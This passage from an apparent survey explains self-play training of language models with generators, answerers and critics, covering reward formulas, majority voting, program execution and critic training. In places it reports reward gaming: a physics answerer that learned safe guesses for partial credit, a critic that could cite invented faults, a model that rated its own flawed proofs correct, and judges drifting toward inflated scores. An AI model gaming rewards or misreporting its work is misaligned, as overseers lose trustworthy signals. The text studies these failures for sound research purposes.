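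Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, prove that this reversal occurs in a simple mathematical model whenever the answerer's ability passes the difficulty of the generator's questions. The proof covers one small update, so it shows that the problem can happen but not how often. They also reproduced R-Zero and found that the fourth version of the generator wrote easier questions than the third for every version of the answerer, and the fifth wrote harder ones again. The answerer's accuracy on the questions aimed at it averaged about 44%, with no trend towards 50%. This shortfall may also arise because R-Zero's reward depends on how often the answers agree, whereas Fan and colleagues measured how often they were correct.

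Their remedy is to measure difficulty with an answerer that never changes. The generator receives a document and a target, and a critic checks that the question is based on the document. If it is, then

reward = 1 − |measured solve rate − target|

and if it isn't, the reward is −1. With a target of 0.8 and six correct answers out of eight, for instance, the reward is 0.95. Once trained, the generator writes questions for a range of targets, and the answerer works through them from easy to hard.

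Across three base models and nine tests, the full method raised average scores by 10.9 points. Fan and colleagues also changed how the answerer gets its pseudo-labels, so the gain can't all be attributed to the generator. Because the measure of difficulty is fixed, a question that the original answerer solves half the time may be trivial for the trained one. A generator that has stopped learning also can't adapt to what the answerer finds difficult later.

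### Keeping the questions varied

A difficulty reward alone gives the generator no reason to vary its questions. If the answerer solves tank problems half the time, a generator that writes nothing else earns the maximum. R-Zero therefore subtracts a repetition penalty, which Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, describe in detail. A program compares every pair of questions in a batch with BLEU, a measure of shared words and phrases that comes from research on machine translation. It groups similar questions into clusters and charges each question for its cluster's share of the batch:

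repetition penalty = questions in the cluster ÷ questions in the batch

If 20 questions in a batch of 100 are near-identical tank problems, each loses 0.2, while a question unlike any other loses 0.01. If the penalty has the same weight as the peaked reward, a tank problem with a 50% solve rate earns 0.8 in total, and an original question with a 75% solve rate earns 0.49. The penalty discourages very large clusters, but a question from a moderately sized cluster still earns more than an original one that is somewhat too easy.

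A generator can also score higher on a measure of varied wording without asking more varied questions. Yu and colleagues found that the variety of two-word phrases in R-Zero's questions fell from 35 to below 20 on their scale in the first 50 training steps. This measure then rose again, but only as the questions became much longer, and longer questions naturally contain more distinct phrases. The questions became harder over the same period, and Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to their length as well.

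Li and colleagues found repetition that comparing the questions' wording can miss. R-Zero's generator had written three versions, each with a different opening, of a question about arranging the letters of "MATHEMATICS" so that no two vowels are adjacent. Other groups of questions changed the numbers or the story but needed the same method. An answerer trained on such a group would practise one skill many times.

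The penalty also compares questions only within a single batch. A generator can write about tanks in one round, trains in the next and tanks again in the third without being penalized for the repetition. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check new questions against the most similar ones from earlier rounds. The share it labeled duplicates rose from 71% to 84% even as R-Zero's repetition penalty fell. GPT-4o had strict instructions to count two questions as duplicates if they used the same technique, so the increase is more informative than the exact level.

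To catch repeated skills, Li and colleagues have a second model translate each question into a short program that would solve it, with neutral names replacing words like "apples" or "trains". Another model converts the program into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar programs get similar lists. Questions that are worded differently but solved the same way therefore count as similar when the penalty is calculated.

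To catch repetition between rounds, they store the embeddings of earlier questions in a memory. A new question pays a penalty for being too similar to its closest match in the memory, and another for being too similar to the stored questions on average:

memory penalty = ½ × (highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ × (average similarity − 0.25)

Either bracket counts as zero if it would be negative. For example, a question with a highest similarity of 0.9 and an average of 0.45 would lose 0.3. The answerer also retrains on some old questions, which make up 30% of its training set, so that it doesn't forget them as the new ones change.

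Over five rounds, these changes raised Qwen3-4B's average on seven mathematics tests from 42.6% to 52.6%. R-Zero peaked at 49.1% after three rounds and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. Removing the memory and the repeated practice together lowered the final score by 2.97 points, and removing the comparison of solution methods lowered it by 2.09. The share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53% over the rounds. The questions did not become easier as they became more varied, since the answerer solved between 47% and 50.5% of each new round's questions before training on them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that comparing solution methods may not work in subjects whose questions are hard to turn into programs.

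### When training the generator pays off

The clearest test of whether training the generator helps is to freeze it and keep everything else the same. Acikgoz and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The full method raised the model's average on five tool-use tests from 24.85% to 47.84%, while the version with a frozen generator reached 41.65%. Training the generator therefore added 6.19 points, but nearly three-quarters of the improvement came without it.

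Other experiments also found that training the generator helps. When Yu and colleagues left their generator untrained, the answerer scored 3.0 points lower in mathematics and 1.5 points lower in general reasoning. Liu, Jin and colleagues replaced their generator with a fixed model of 32 billion parameters. Qwen3-4B scored 43.0% with this larger generator and 44.9% when it trained as its own generator. For Qwen3-8B, the scores were 45.6% and 48.7%. Adapting the generator to the answerer seems to have helped more than the larger model's extra ability.

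These results conflict on whether the generator and answerer should share weights. SPICE uses one model for both roles and still improves, but in Tool-R0, sharing weights lowered performance by 17.42 points, far more than freezing the generator did. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that inventing varied tasks and making precise tool calls require conflicting weight updates. SPICE's two roles also differ, so whether this explanation holds probably depends on the task.

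In a student project at Stanford, training the generator worsened the results. The answerer was a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learning Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The generator was a tiny network that chose only how many numbers to use and how large to make the numbers and target. A program then wrote a solvable puzzle to match. The generator's reward was the variance p(1 − p), plus a small bonus for varying its choices.

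After 100 training steps, the answerer averaged 40.5% on 50 test puzzles, compared with 59.0% for one trained on a fixed, curated dataset. An answerer trained on puzzles generated with random settings averaged 49.4%, so the generator's learned settings were worse for training than random ones. The answerer had scored 48.9% at step 25 and then declined. The generator had settled on a single hard setting, and the answerer was practising an increasingly narrow set of puzzles.

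This happened because the variety bonus was small. It was 0.01 times the entropy of the generator's choices, a measure of how evenly the generator spreads them. With 36 possible settings, for example, a perfectly even spread has an entropy of about 3.6, so the bonus is worth less than 0.04. Moving from a setting with a 25% solve rate to one at 50% adds 0.0625 to the difficulty reward, so the generator gains by giving up variety. Multiplying the bonus by ten makes it worth up to 0.36, more than the maximum difficulty reward of 0.25.

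The student tried weights of 0.1 and 0.3, and accuracy recovered to about 51%. Random settings had scored 49.4%, so the learned choice of difficulty still added little. Replacing half of each batch with curated puzzles then raised accuracy to 58.3%, and the test was too small to distinguish this from the fixed dataset's result. The fixed dataset had an advantage in this comparison because its puzzles closely resembled those in the test.

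Tool-R0 avoids the same collapse partly by relying less on the generator for variety. It randomly picks a subject, a type of conversation, and the number of tools and calls, and puts these in the generator's prompt. Afterwards it removes near-duplicates and balances easy, medium and hard tasks. Acikgoz and colleagues also compared their method with training on four existing tool-use datasets. The best of these gave 46.06%, compared with 47.84% for Tool-R0. Unlike the Countdown puzzles, those datasets did not come from the same sources as the tests.

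### Grounding questions in documents

Unlike a prompt that only names a subject, a document can also give the generator facts it doesn't know. In SPICE, the generator reads a passage from one of 20,000 web documents and writes a question with an answer taken from the text. The answerer sees only the question. One model can play both roles and still challenge itself, because the generator can look up an answer that the answerer has to work out.

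Liu, Jin and colleagues show how the generator's questions changed during training. Given a passage about the sizes of the Sun and Moon, an early version asked for the Moon's diameter, which the passage stated. A later version described a distant planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse, and asked how far away the star was. The answerer had to compare the ratios of size and distance, but the generator could still check the answer against the real distance in the passage.

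Both the generator and the answerer improved. An answerer frozen early in training solved 55% of the questions the generator wrote at that stage, but only 35% of those the final generator wrote. With the generator frozen instead, the answerer's solve rate rose from 55% to 85%. Qwen3-4B's average across all eleven tests rose from 35.8% to 44.9%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 43.0% to 48.7%. In a separate comparison, Qwen3-4B reached 43.9% when trained with documents and 40.7% when trained without them.

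The choice of documents affected what the answerer learned. Training with mathematics documents alone gave average scores of 53.4% in mathematics and 29.8% in general reasoning. General documents gave 44.4% and 37.0%, and a mixture gave 50.6% and 35.0%. A developer can therefore influence what the answerer learns by choosing the generator's documents, without writing any questions. The documents don't guarantee correct answers, though, because the generator can still misinterpret a passage or write a question that the passage doesn't answer.

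### Adding a little human data

Example questions are another way to keep a generator from drifting. R-Few, which Yu and colleagues built on R-Zero, puts between zero and five examples in the generator's prompt for each question, drawn at random from a small human-labelled set. The prompts without examples leave the generator free to explore. The answerer trains on generated and human questions with solve rates between 30% and 70%.

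The human examples came from WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 questions from the web. One version of R-Few used 1% of them (roughly 2,300) and another used 5% (roughly 11,600). The model General-Reasoner was trained on the whole collection. The table gives average scores across nine tests.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| R-Zero, no human questions | 48.2% | 53.7% |
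| R-Few, 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| R-Few, 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| SPICE, documents only | 51.4% | 55.4% |
| General-Reasoner, all of WebInstruct | 54.3% | 56.0% |

The larger model did as well when trained on 5% of the human data as on all of it, but the smaller model scored 3.6 points lower with 5%. The smaller model did better with SPICE's unlabelled documents than with either amount of human data, although Yu and colleagues took SPICE's scores from its own report instead of running it themselves.

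The human questions account for only part of the difference between R-Zero and R-Few. R-Few also selects questions by solve rate while training the answerer, and turning that selection off lowered the larger model's scores by 1.9 points in mathematics and 0.8 in general reasoning. But selection would not explain one effect of the human examples: they kept the length and variety of the generator's questions stable, while R-Zero's questions grew longer and longer. Yu and colleagues also found that examples usually helped most in their own subject, and that mathematics examples helped most widely.

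## Training the answerer without an answer key

The answerer can learn from what the generator writes only if something separates right answers from wrong ones. Developers without human answers for comparison can use four substitutes, which suit different tasks.

| Source of the signal | An answer counts as correct if | Tasks it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | it matches the answerer's most common answer | questions with one short answer, such as a number |
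| Execution | running a program or simulation gives the same result | code, simulated physics and other tasks that a computer can run |
| Answer known in advance | it matches the answer the generator started from | factual questions about names, dates or places |
| Critic's score | a critic model rates it highly | any task, including open-ended writing |

### Majority vote

Voting needs nothing beyond the answerer itself. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built a complete loop on it. They start with two copies of one base model, a generator and an answerer, and use a count of matching answers in place of a critic. Each round has three stages:

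1. The generator trains for five steps while the answerer stays fixed. The prompt asks for a competition-style mathematics problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The answerer tries each question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. The generator earns the peaked difficulty reward minus the repetition penalty.
2. The trained generator writes 8,000 questions, and the answerer tries each of them ten times. The researchers keep a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the most common one.
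3. The answerer trains on the remaining questions for 15 steps with GRPO. An answer earns 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.

The solve rate here measures agreement, not correctness. The filter removes questions with very little agreement, which are often ambiguous or badly posed. It also removes questions on which eight or more answers agree, because the answerer has little left to learn from them, although their pseudo-labels are probably the most reliable. The remaining training questions are those on which the vote was split. Even so, Qwen3-4B's average score was 1.7 points lower in mathematics and 4.5 points lower in general reasoning without the filter. The 4.5 points are almost all of its gain in general reasoning.

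After three rounds, Qwen3-4B's average on seven mathematics tests had risen from 42.6% to 49.9%, and Qwen3-8B's from 48.6% to 53.7%. Two models derived from Meta's Llama gained less, 2.7 and 2.1 points. Qwen3-4B also rose from 26.3% to 31.2% on three general reasoning tests, although all the training questions were mathematical. Huang and colleagues report a general reasoning gain of 7.5 points in their abstract, which is more than these scores imply. When an untrained generator wrote the questions, voting still produced about a third of Qwen3-4B's gain in mathematics and two-thirds of Qwen3-8B's.

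Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on a set of mathematics questions with human-supplied answers, using the same settings. Its average over the seven tests was only 0.6 points higher than after training with R-Zero. Training with R-Zero first and then on the human-supplied answers raised the average by 2.35 points over training on those answers alone. So over a few rounds, voted labels can be nearly as useful as human-supplied ones for a small model learning mathematics.

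R-Zero's pseudo-labels became less accurate as the questions got harder. Huang and colleagues checked the labels for 200 questions from each round against GPT-4o's answers and found that 79% were correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. A separate check with Google's Gemini gave 71%, 56% and 49%, then 42% in a fourth round. Both models make mistakes, so the decline is better established than the exact percentages. Chengsong Huang, the lead author, acknowledged to VentureBeat that the decline is a fundamental problem for such systems, and called R-Zero a proof of concept.

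Voting was still correcting many errors in the third round. The answerer that entered the round solved 45% of its questions when graded against GPT-4o's answers, while 63% of the pseudo-labels were right. Voting can correct errors when the wrong answers are scattered. If four of ten attempts give the correct answer, 48, and the other six give six different wrong numbers, 48 wins the vote even though most attempts were wrong.

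The method also requires a program to recognise when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers but not for open-ended writing such as eulogies, where two good answers will differ. Huang and colleagues therefore limit R-Zero to subjects with objectively correct answers, and name creative writing and dialogue as tasks it can't yet handle.

### When the majority is wrong

Suppose that in eight attempts at the tank problem, five overlook the tap and give 30 minutes, and three give the correct 48. The vote makes 30 the pseudo-label. The five wrong answers earn a reward of 1 and the three correct ones earn 0, so the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. GRPO's advantages are then

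wrong answers: (1 − 0.625) ÷ 0.484 = +0.77

correct answers: (0 − 0.625) ÷ 0.484 = −1.29

Training makes the mistake more likely, and it penalizes each correct answer more than it rewards each wrong one. R-Zero's filter would keep this question, because 62.5% agreement is within its accepted range, and the generator would earn a difficulty reward of 0.75 for writing it. If seven of eight attempts give 30 in the next round, the answerer will appear, by the system's own measure, to have nearly mastered the question.

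The usual argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied juries in the eighteenth century. Suppose five voters answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability p. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has the probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The majority is right 68% of the time when p = 60%, but only 32% of the time when p = 40%, because all the wrong votes on a yes-or-no question go to the same answer.

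The votes are probably not independent when they all come from one model. Random sampling changes the wording and sometimes a step in the reasoning, but every attempt uses the same weights. A model that tends to overlook taps will tend to do so on every attempt. Its attempts at one question may be separate random draws, but the chance of success differs greatly between questions, and a single average does not show this.

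For example, suppose a model answers a set of yes-or-no questions. It is right in 90% of its attempts on 60% of the questions, and in only 15% of its attempts on the rest. Its average is 60%, the same as the voters above. A majority vote over five attempts is right on about 99% of the first group and 3% of the second, or just under 61% overall. Voting adds less than one percentage point, whereas independent voters would have gained eight. An answerer that learns to reproduce the majority answers becomes more consistent on both groups, including on the questions it gets wrong.

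Having several models vote would help to the extent that their mistakes differ, but developers train many models on overlapping text, and some on one another's outputs. Sharing weights between the generator and the answerer also seems to make the labels worse. When Huang and colleagues used one model for both roles, Gemini judged 63% of the first round's pseudo-labels correct, compared with 71% for separate models. By the third round, the figures had fallen to 33% and 49%. The shared model's mathematics score peaked after one round, while the separate answerer improved for three. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote.

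### Running a program to get the answer

A vote on the tank problem can be wrong because nobody has reliably worked out the answer. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by asking only about computer programs, whose results can be found by running them. One model acts as both generator and answerer. As generator, it writes a short program in the programming language Python, along with an input for it. A Python interpreter then runs the program on that input to produce the output.

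Take a program that receives a tank's volume, its drain rate and its tap rate, and returns the time the tank takes to empty. With the input (240, 8, 3), it returns 48. Zhao and colleagues hide a different part of this record in each of three task types:

- **Deduction:** The answerer sees the program and the input, and predicts the output, 48.
- **Abduction:** The answerer sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that produces it. Besides the original input, (96, 5, 3) would also be correct. The interpreter runs the program on whatever input the answerer suggests and checks that the result is 48.
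- **Induction:** The answerer sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. The new program also has to work on inputs that the answerer hasn't seen, so it can't simply list the known results.

If the generator mistakenly adds the tap's flow to the drain's, the program returns about 21.8 instead of 48. The correct answer to the deduction task is then 21.8, because the task is to predict what this program returns, not how long a real tank takes. The interpreter can therefore still check the answer correctly, although the task may have little to do with tanks.

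Before using a program, the system checks that it runs and returns something, avoids certain packages that could damage the computer, and gives the same output when run twice. The last check excludes most programs with random results, which have no single correct output, but a program that simulates one coin toss still passes half the time. The loop began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. As the loop continued, the generator's prompt included some of its earlier tasks and a request to write something different.

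Zhao and colleagues' update rule resembles GRPO, but it compares each reward with the average for the same role and task type instead of with the rewards for other answers to the same question. This keeps an unusually difficult set of abduction tasks, for example, from distorting the rewards for deduction.

Training on these tasks raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model specialised in programming, from 56.6% to 61.6% on three programming tests. Its score on six mathematics tests rose more, from 23.9% to 39.1%, even though it had practised only on programs. The average of these two scores rose from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best earlier model in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 curated mathematics questions, averaged 48.6%.

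That comparison favors Absolute Zero because its model started from the programming version of Qwen2.5-7B, while the earlier model started from the general version. When Zhao and colleagues also started from the general version, their reported gains imply an average of about 46.8%, 1.8 points below the model trained on human questions. The gains also depend on what the starting model can already do. Programming models with 3 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7 and 13.2 points, while Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2, less than the 4.5 it gained from human data.

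Accurate labels alone do not make one method better than another. In Huang and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-4B, Absolute Zero scored 46.4% on the mathematics tests and R-Zero scored 49.9%. On Qwen3-8B, they scored 52.7% and 53.7%. R-Zero's pseudo-labels were often wrong, but its questions were mathematical, like the tests. Practice on the relevant subject probably made up for many bad labels, at least during the first three rounds.

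Zhao and colleagues found that a model trained from Llama-3.1-8B occasionally wrote what they call concerning reasoning on the way to an answer. A reward for correct answers does not discourage this, because the interpreter checks only the result.

### Simulated physics

A physics simulator can replace the interpreter for questions about moving objects. *PhysEvolve* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes images and video as well as text. The generator writes a program that describes a scene with objects such as balls, walls and pits. The simulator runs the scene, then runs it again from the same starting conditions with some objects removed. The software uses the results to fill in a multiple-choice question, such as which pit a ball would reach if a certain wall were gone. The answerer sees only a video of the original scene, so it has to infer what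 would happen without the removed objects. If the ball never settles, or removing the wall makes no difference, the software drops the question.

Hu and colleagues found that even an exact simulator can provide a misleading reward. A simpler version of their system asked for quantities such as an object's later position, and gave partial credit for answers close to the truth. On one task type, the answerer averaged 0.373 out of 1 over 100 rounds but never gave an exactly correct answer. On another, it averaged 0.787 with only 5.4% exactly correct. It had learned safe guesses, such as saying that an object started at rest. Partial credit also distorts the peaked difficulty reward, because the average score is used as a solve rate. A question with an average score of 0.373 earns a reward of about 0.75, even if the answerer never solved it. The final version gives credit only for choosing the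 correct option.

Accuracy improved mainly on questions like those in training. On PhysBench, a broad test of physical understanding, accuracy on throwing questions rose from 46.1% to 54.9%, but the overall score rose only from 52.9% to 53.5%, and the perception score fell by 4.35 points. The largest gain was on another test, ContPhy, where accuracy on questions about how to get a ball into a chosen pit rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, though there were only 90 such questions. Hu and colleagues regard this as evidence that the model learned general principles, because the training scenes contained only rigid objects and the test scenes include soft ones. But the test questions are worded much like one of the training templates, so familiarity with the format may explain part of the gain. Each version was trained only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

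### Starting from a known answer

Many factual questions can't be settled by running a program. For these, a developer can choose the answer first and have the generator write a question that leads to it. The early reading-comprehension pipeline of Puri and colleagues also started from answers, but it took them from a paragraph that the answerer could read. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains models that find answers with a search engine, so the answerer must also locate the relevant documents.

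In one example, the chosen answer is Castle Drogo. The generator searches an archive of Wikipedia and finds that Edwin Lutyens designed the castle and created a garden at Hestercombe House with Gertrude Jekyll. It then writes a question asking for the name of the twentieth-century castle in Devon by the architect who worked with Jekyll on the Hestercombe garden. The answerer has to identify Lutyens before it can find the castle.

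The generator earns the linear difficulty reward, so the system has to screen out unanswerable questions. Lu and colleagues discard questions that are very short or contain the answer. To check that the rest can be answered, they give a model the documents that the generator found, but no search engine, and discard any question whose chosen answer the model can't work out. By default this checking model is Qwen2.5-32B, which is larger than most of the models they train. The answerer then tries each remaining question five times, using the search engine, and a language model judges whether its answers match the chosen one.

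Across seven question-answering tests, this raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 41.5% to 49.5%. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was much better to begin with, went from 55.1% to 58.5%. Nearly all of the smaller model's gain depended on the solvability check:

| | Three general tests | Four tests that need several facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2% | 36.5% |
| Trained without the check | 49.5% | 36.7% |
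| Trained with the check | 60.0% | 41.6% |

A generator can still write a question that passes the check but is impossible to answer. For example, if it has found biographies of five people, it can ask who was born earliest. The checking model can compare the five dates, but an answerer searching the whole archive cannot know which five people the question means. Lu and colleagues make such questions less likely to pass by mixing unrelated documents into the check. Adding four documents gave the best results, while adding one or seven gave worse results on the harder tests than adding none. This uneven pattern suggests that some of the differences are due to chance.

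The check also can't rule out other correct answers. If two castles fit the question, an answerer that names the one not chosen is marked wrong.

Lu and colleagues also tried penalising invalid questions with a reward of −0.1 instead of 0. The generator's output became more random, and the share of valid questions fell almost to zero. The answerer's training reward still rose, because the answerer kept practising the same stored questions. A rising reward is therefore weak evidence of progress unless someone also tests the answerer on new questions.

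Lu and colleagues describe their method as working without supervision, but people helped supply the starting answers. The researchers took 50,000 of them from public training sets, including the training sets for two of the seven tests. Reusing existing answers takes much less work than writing new questions and answers, but the method needs a stock of suitable answers in each new field. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes a search system that uses no curated questions or answers and instead guides the generator with the answerer's results.

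Using a language model to compare answers creates another uncertainty. The comparison is easy when the answers are "Castle Drogo" and "Drogo Castle", but harder when an answer is vague or hedged. Lu and colleagues use a language model as the judge in both training and the final tests. If the judge is too lenient towards one kind of answer, the answerer can learn to give it, and its test score will rise too.

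### Scoring by a critic

For tasks whose answers can't be verified, training can use a critic's score as the reward, as in the J-Zero system of Chu and colleagues. The answerer's progress then depends on how well the critic judges its answers.

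## How the critic judges and how it is trained

A critic can return a verdict, a score, a choice between two answers, or written comments. The table shows what each might look like when an answerer overlooks the tap and says the tank takes 30 minutes to empty.

| Form | Example | What it can train |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | Reject | The answerer, by selecting examples or as a reward of 0 or 1 |
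| Rubric score | 0.5 out of 1, for a sound method that leaves out one flow | The answerer, as a graded reward or by pairing a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one |
| Pairwise choice | The answer of 48 minutes is better | The answerer, through preference pairs, or another critic that gives scores |
| Written critique | "The tap refills the tank while it drains" | The answerer, which learns from revising its answer |

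Verdicts are the easiest form to teach, because the developer only needs to know whether each answer was right. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a critic for coding agents, which are models that work through a programming task in many steps. The critic reads a record of the agent's work and predicts whether the code passes its tests. It gets a reward of +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The researchers first trained it to imitate written reasoning on a small part of the data, but the other 91.3% had only test results.

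A verdict treats all accepted answers alike, so if the critic accepts every attempt at a question, GRPO learns nothing from that question. A score can still separate the attempts, but GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which can magnify tiny differences. Two answers with scores of 0.80 and 0.81 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 1, so the answerer learns from the gap even if it is only noise.

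A rubric makes scores more consistent by listing what the critic should look for. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), the critic takes one criterion at a time and marks it as satisfied, violated or not applicable. For a violation, it must also give the number of the faulty step and copy the action that broke the criterion word for word, so a program can check that the action is in the record.

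The list itself may be incomplete or too lenient. *OS-Themis* (2026) describes a system for judging agents that operate software through its graphical interface. The system sets milestones for each task, and a reviewer model looks for missing or vague ones before a judge model gives a reward of 0 or 1. Stricter milestones make the system reject some correct attempts. The researchers argue that this is worthwhile in reinforcement learning as long as the system still accepts most of them, because every wrong attempt it accepts reinforces a mistake.

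Written critiques carry the most information and are the hardest to reward. A critic could correctly reject the answer of 30 minutes but claim that the answerer misread the drain rate. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) points out that a reward for the verdict alone would count this critique as good. The researchers therefore have the model revise its answer several times using the critique, and add a reward based on how many revisions are correct. A critique that blames the drain rate should then earn less than one that mentions the tap.

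### Keeping the critic frozen

The simplest way to use a critic in a loop is to train it beforehand and then leave it unchanged. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) does this for agents that propose changes to machine-learning programs. Testing each proposal with an experiment takes a lot of computation, so a critic predicts whether the change would improve the result, leave it the same or make it worse. In one test, the critic supplied the entire reward. It judged each proposal several times, and the proposal earned +1 if the majority verdict was "improve" and −1 otherwise. The researchers chose 16 judgments per proposal to balance reliability against computation. They report that the critic's rewards remained useful for training even without experiments to confirm them.

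A frozen critic applies the same standard in every round, and a developer can test it before relying on it. *Reward Engine* (2026) tests the critic on counterexamples and repairs the faults they expose. It accepts a repair only if the critic still handles the earlier cases correctly, and then freezes the critic while it is in use. But no set of tests covers everything an improving answerer might write. Any remaining fault lasts throughout training, which gives the answerer time to learn to exploit it.

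### Learning from experts, with a check on the reasons

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to grade mathematical proofs, which a program can't check by comparing final answers. They collected 17,503 competition problems from the website Art of Problem Solving and had a model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to generally sound ones with small errors or gaps, and 0 to fatally flawed ones. The system has an answerer and a critic but no generator, since models wrote none of the problems.

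The critic reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score. At first its reward depended on the score alone:

score reward = 1 − |critic's score − expert's score|

If an expert gave a proof 0 and the critic gave it 0.5, the critic earned 0.5. The critic could also earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while describing a fault that wasn't there. To prevent this, experts scored a set of the critic's analyses for whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained a second critic, called a meta-verifier, on these ratings and multiplied its rating into the first critic's reward:

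critic's reward = format reward × score reward × rating of the analysis

The format reward is 1 if the response contains the required parts and 0 otherwise. If the meta-verifier rates an analysis 0 because the main fault it reports is invented, the critic now receives no reward, even if its score is accurate.

The average rating of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied those ratings, and the critic was trained to get high ones, so part of the rise may come from analyses that the meta-verifier rates higher but that are no better.

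Checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, and Shao and colleagues used this to replace the experts. The critic analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, that score becomes the proof's label. If it confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets a 1. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

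If one analysis has a 20% chance of catching a subtle error, 16 independent analyses have a 97% chance of catching it. But if each analysis also has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a correct proof, the chance of at least one false alarm in 16 is 56%. Repeated analysis therefore works only if something removes the false alarms, which is the meta-verifier's role. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human labelling. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks.

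They also trained the answerer to assess its own proofs. When they asked it to write and evaluate a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate critic could easily find errors. They therefore based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. A worthless proof earns 0 if the answerer gives it full marks, and 0.24 if the answerer identifies its faults accurately. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

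The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results do not depend on the system's own critic. The results took a great deal of computation. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each, 4,096 in total, before up to 16 rounds of revision.

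### A model that grades its own judgments

A year earlier, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) had added a second layer of judgment without using experts to train it. The method extends the self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues by having Llama-3-8B-Instruct judge its own judgments as well as its responses.

In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts and scored every response 11 times. The researchers made preference pairs from the average scores, as Yuan and colleagues had. But when several responses had similar scores, they picked the shortest good one and the longest bad one, because the critic gave higher scores to long responses and training on those scores alone would have made responses longer every round.

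For each prompt, the critic's training data came from the response whose 11 scores varied most. The model compared the judgments of that response two at a time, in both orders, and the best and worst judgments became a preference pair.

On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 compares chatbot responses, the model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same loop reached 35.5% without training the critic, so most of the improvement came from training the answerer, and training the critic added about four points. The trained critic agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4% of a set of response pairs, counting ties as half, compared with 53.0% for the untrained critic. The set had only 170 pairs, so the difference amounts to about eight pairs.

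The second layer also developed a bias. When two judgments gave different scores, the model preferred the one with the higher score in 63% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the next. As a result, the critic learned to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of five. When nearly every response scores close to the maximum, the scores do little to distinguish better responses from worse ones. The researchers trained the critic only in the first two rounds and the answerer in all four.

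Before the first round, the researchers fine-tuned the model as a judge on responses that people had ranked. The later rounds used no such rankings to correct the second layer, so its preference for high scores could grow.

### Practising on tasks with known answers

Verifiable tasks can tie a critic's standards to something outside the model. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a training framework that combines rewards from verifiable tasks with a "self-critique rubric reward", in which the model evaluates its own outputs. Kimi's announcement of the model says both are needed because a program can check mathematics and competitive programming but not a research report.

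Guo (2025) writes in a blog post on the model that the critic judges subjective work only after it has proved its judgment on tasks with objective results. This should keep the critic from drifting as freely as the second layer in Meta-Rewarding did, because passing or failing a test doesn't depend on the model's opinion. But the method assumes that a model which can recognise working code will also recognise a good report. Some skills probably carry over, such as noticing that a response ignores part of the request, but a critic can't learn from test results whether a report's tone suits its readers.

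### When feedback goes out of date

Even an accurate critic can become less useful as the answerer's mistakes change. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *No More Stale Feedback*, using agents that shop on a simulated website, carry out household tasks, run simulated experiments and search for information. They collected failed attempts from early, middle and late in training and had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the cause of each. The most common causes changed during training in all four settings. Early agents often struggled with basic interaction, while later ones planned poorly or made subtle reasoning errors. Advice on how to use the shopping website would therefore help an early agent but be of little use to a later one.

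Their system, ECHO, trains the critic alongside the answerer. The tasks come from existing test environments, so there is again no generator. The answerer makes an attempt, and the environment's scoring system gives it a score between 0 and 1. The critic sees the attempt and the score and writes eight separate critiques. The answerer then tries again once with each critique, and the critic's reward depends on how much the score improves:

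critic's reward = ln[(1.1 − first score) ÷ (1.1 − revised score)]

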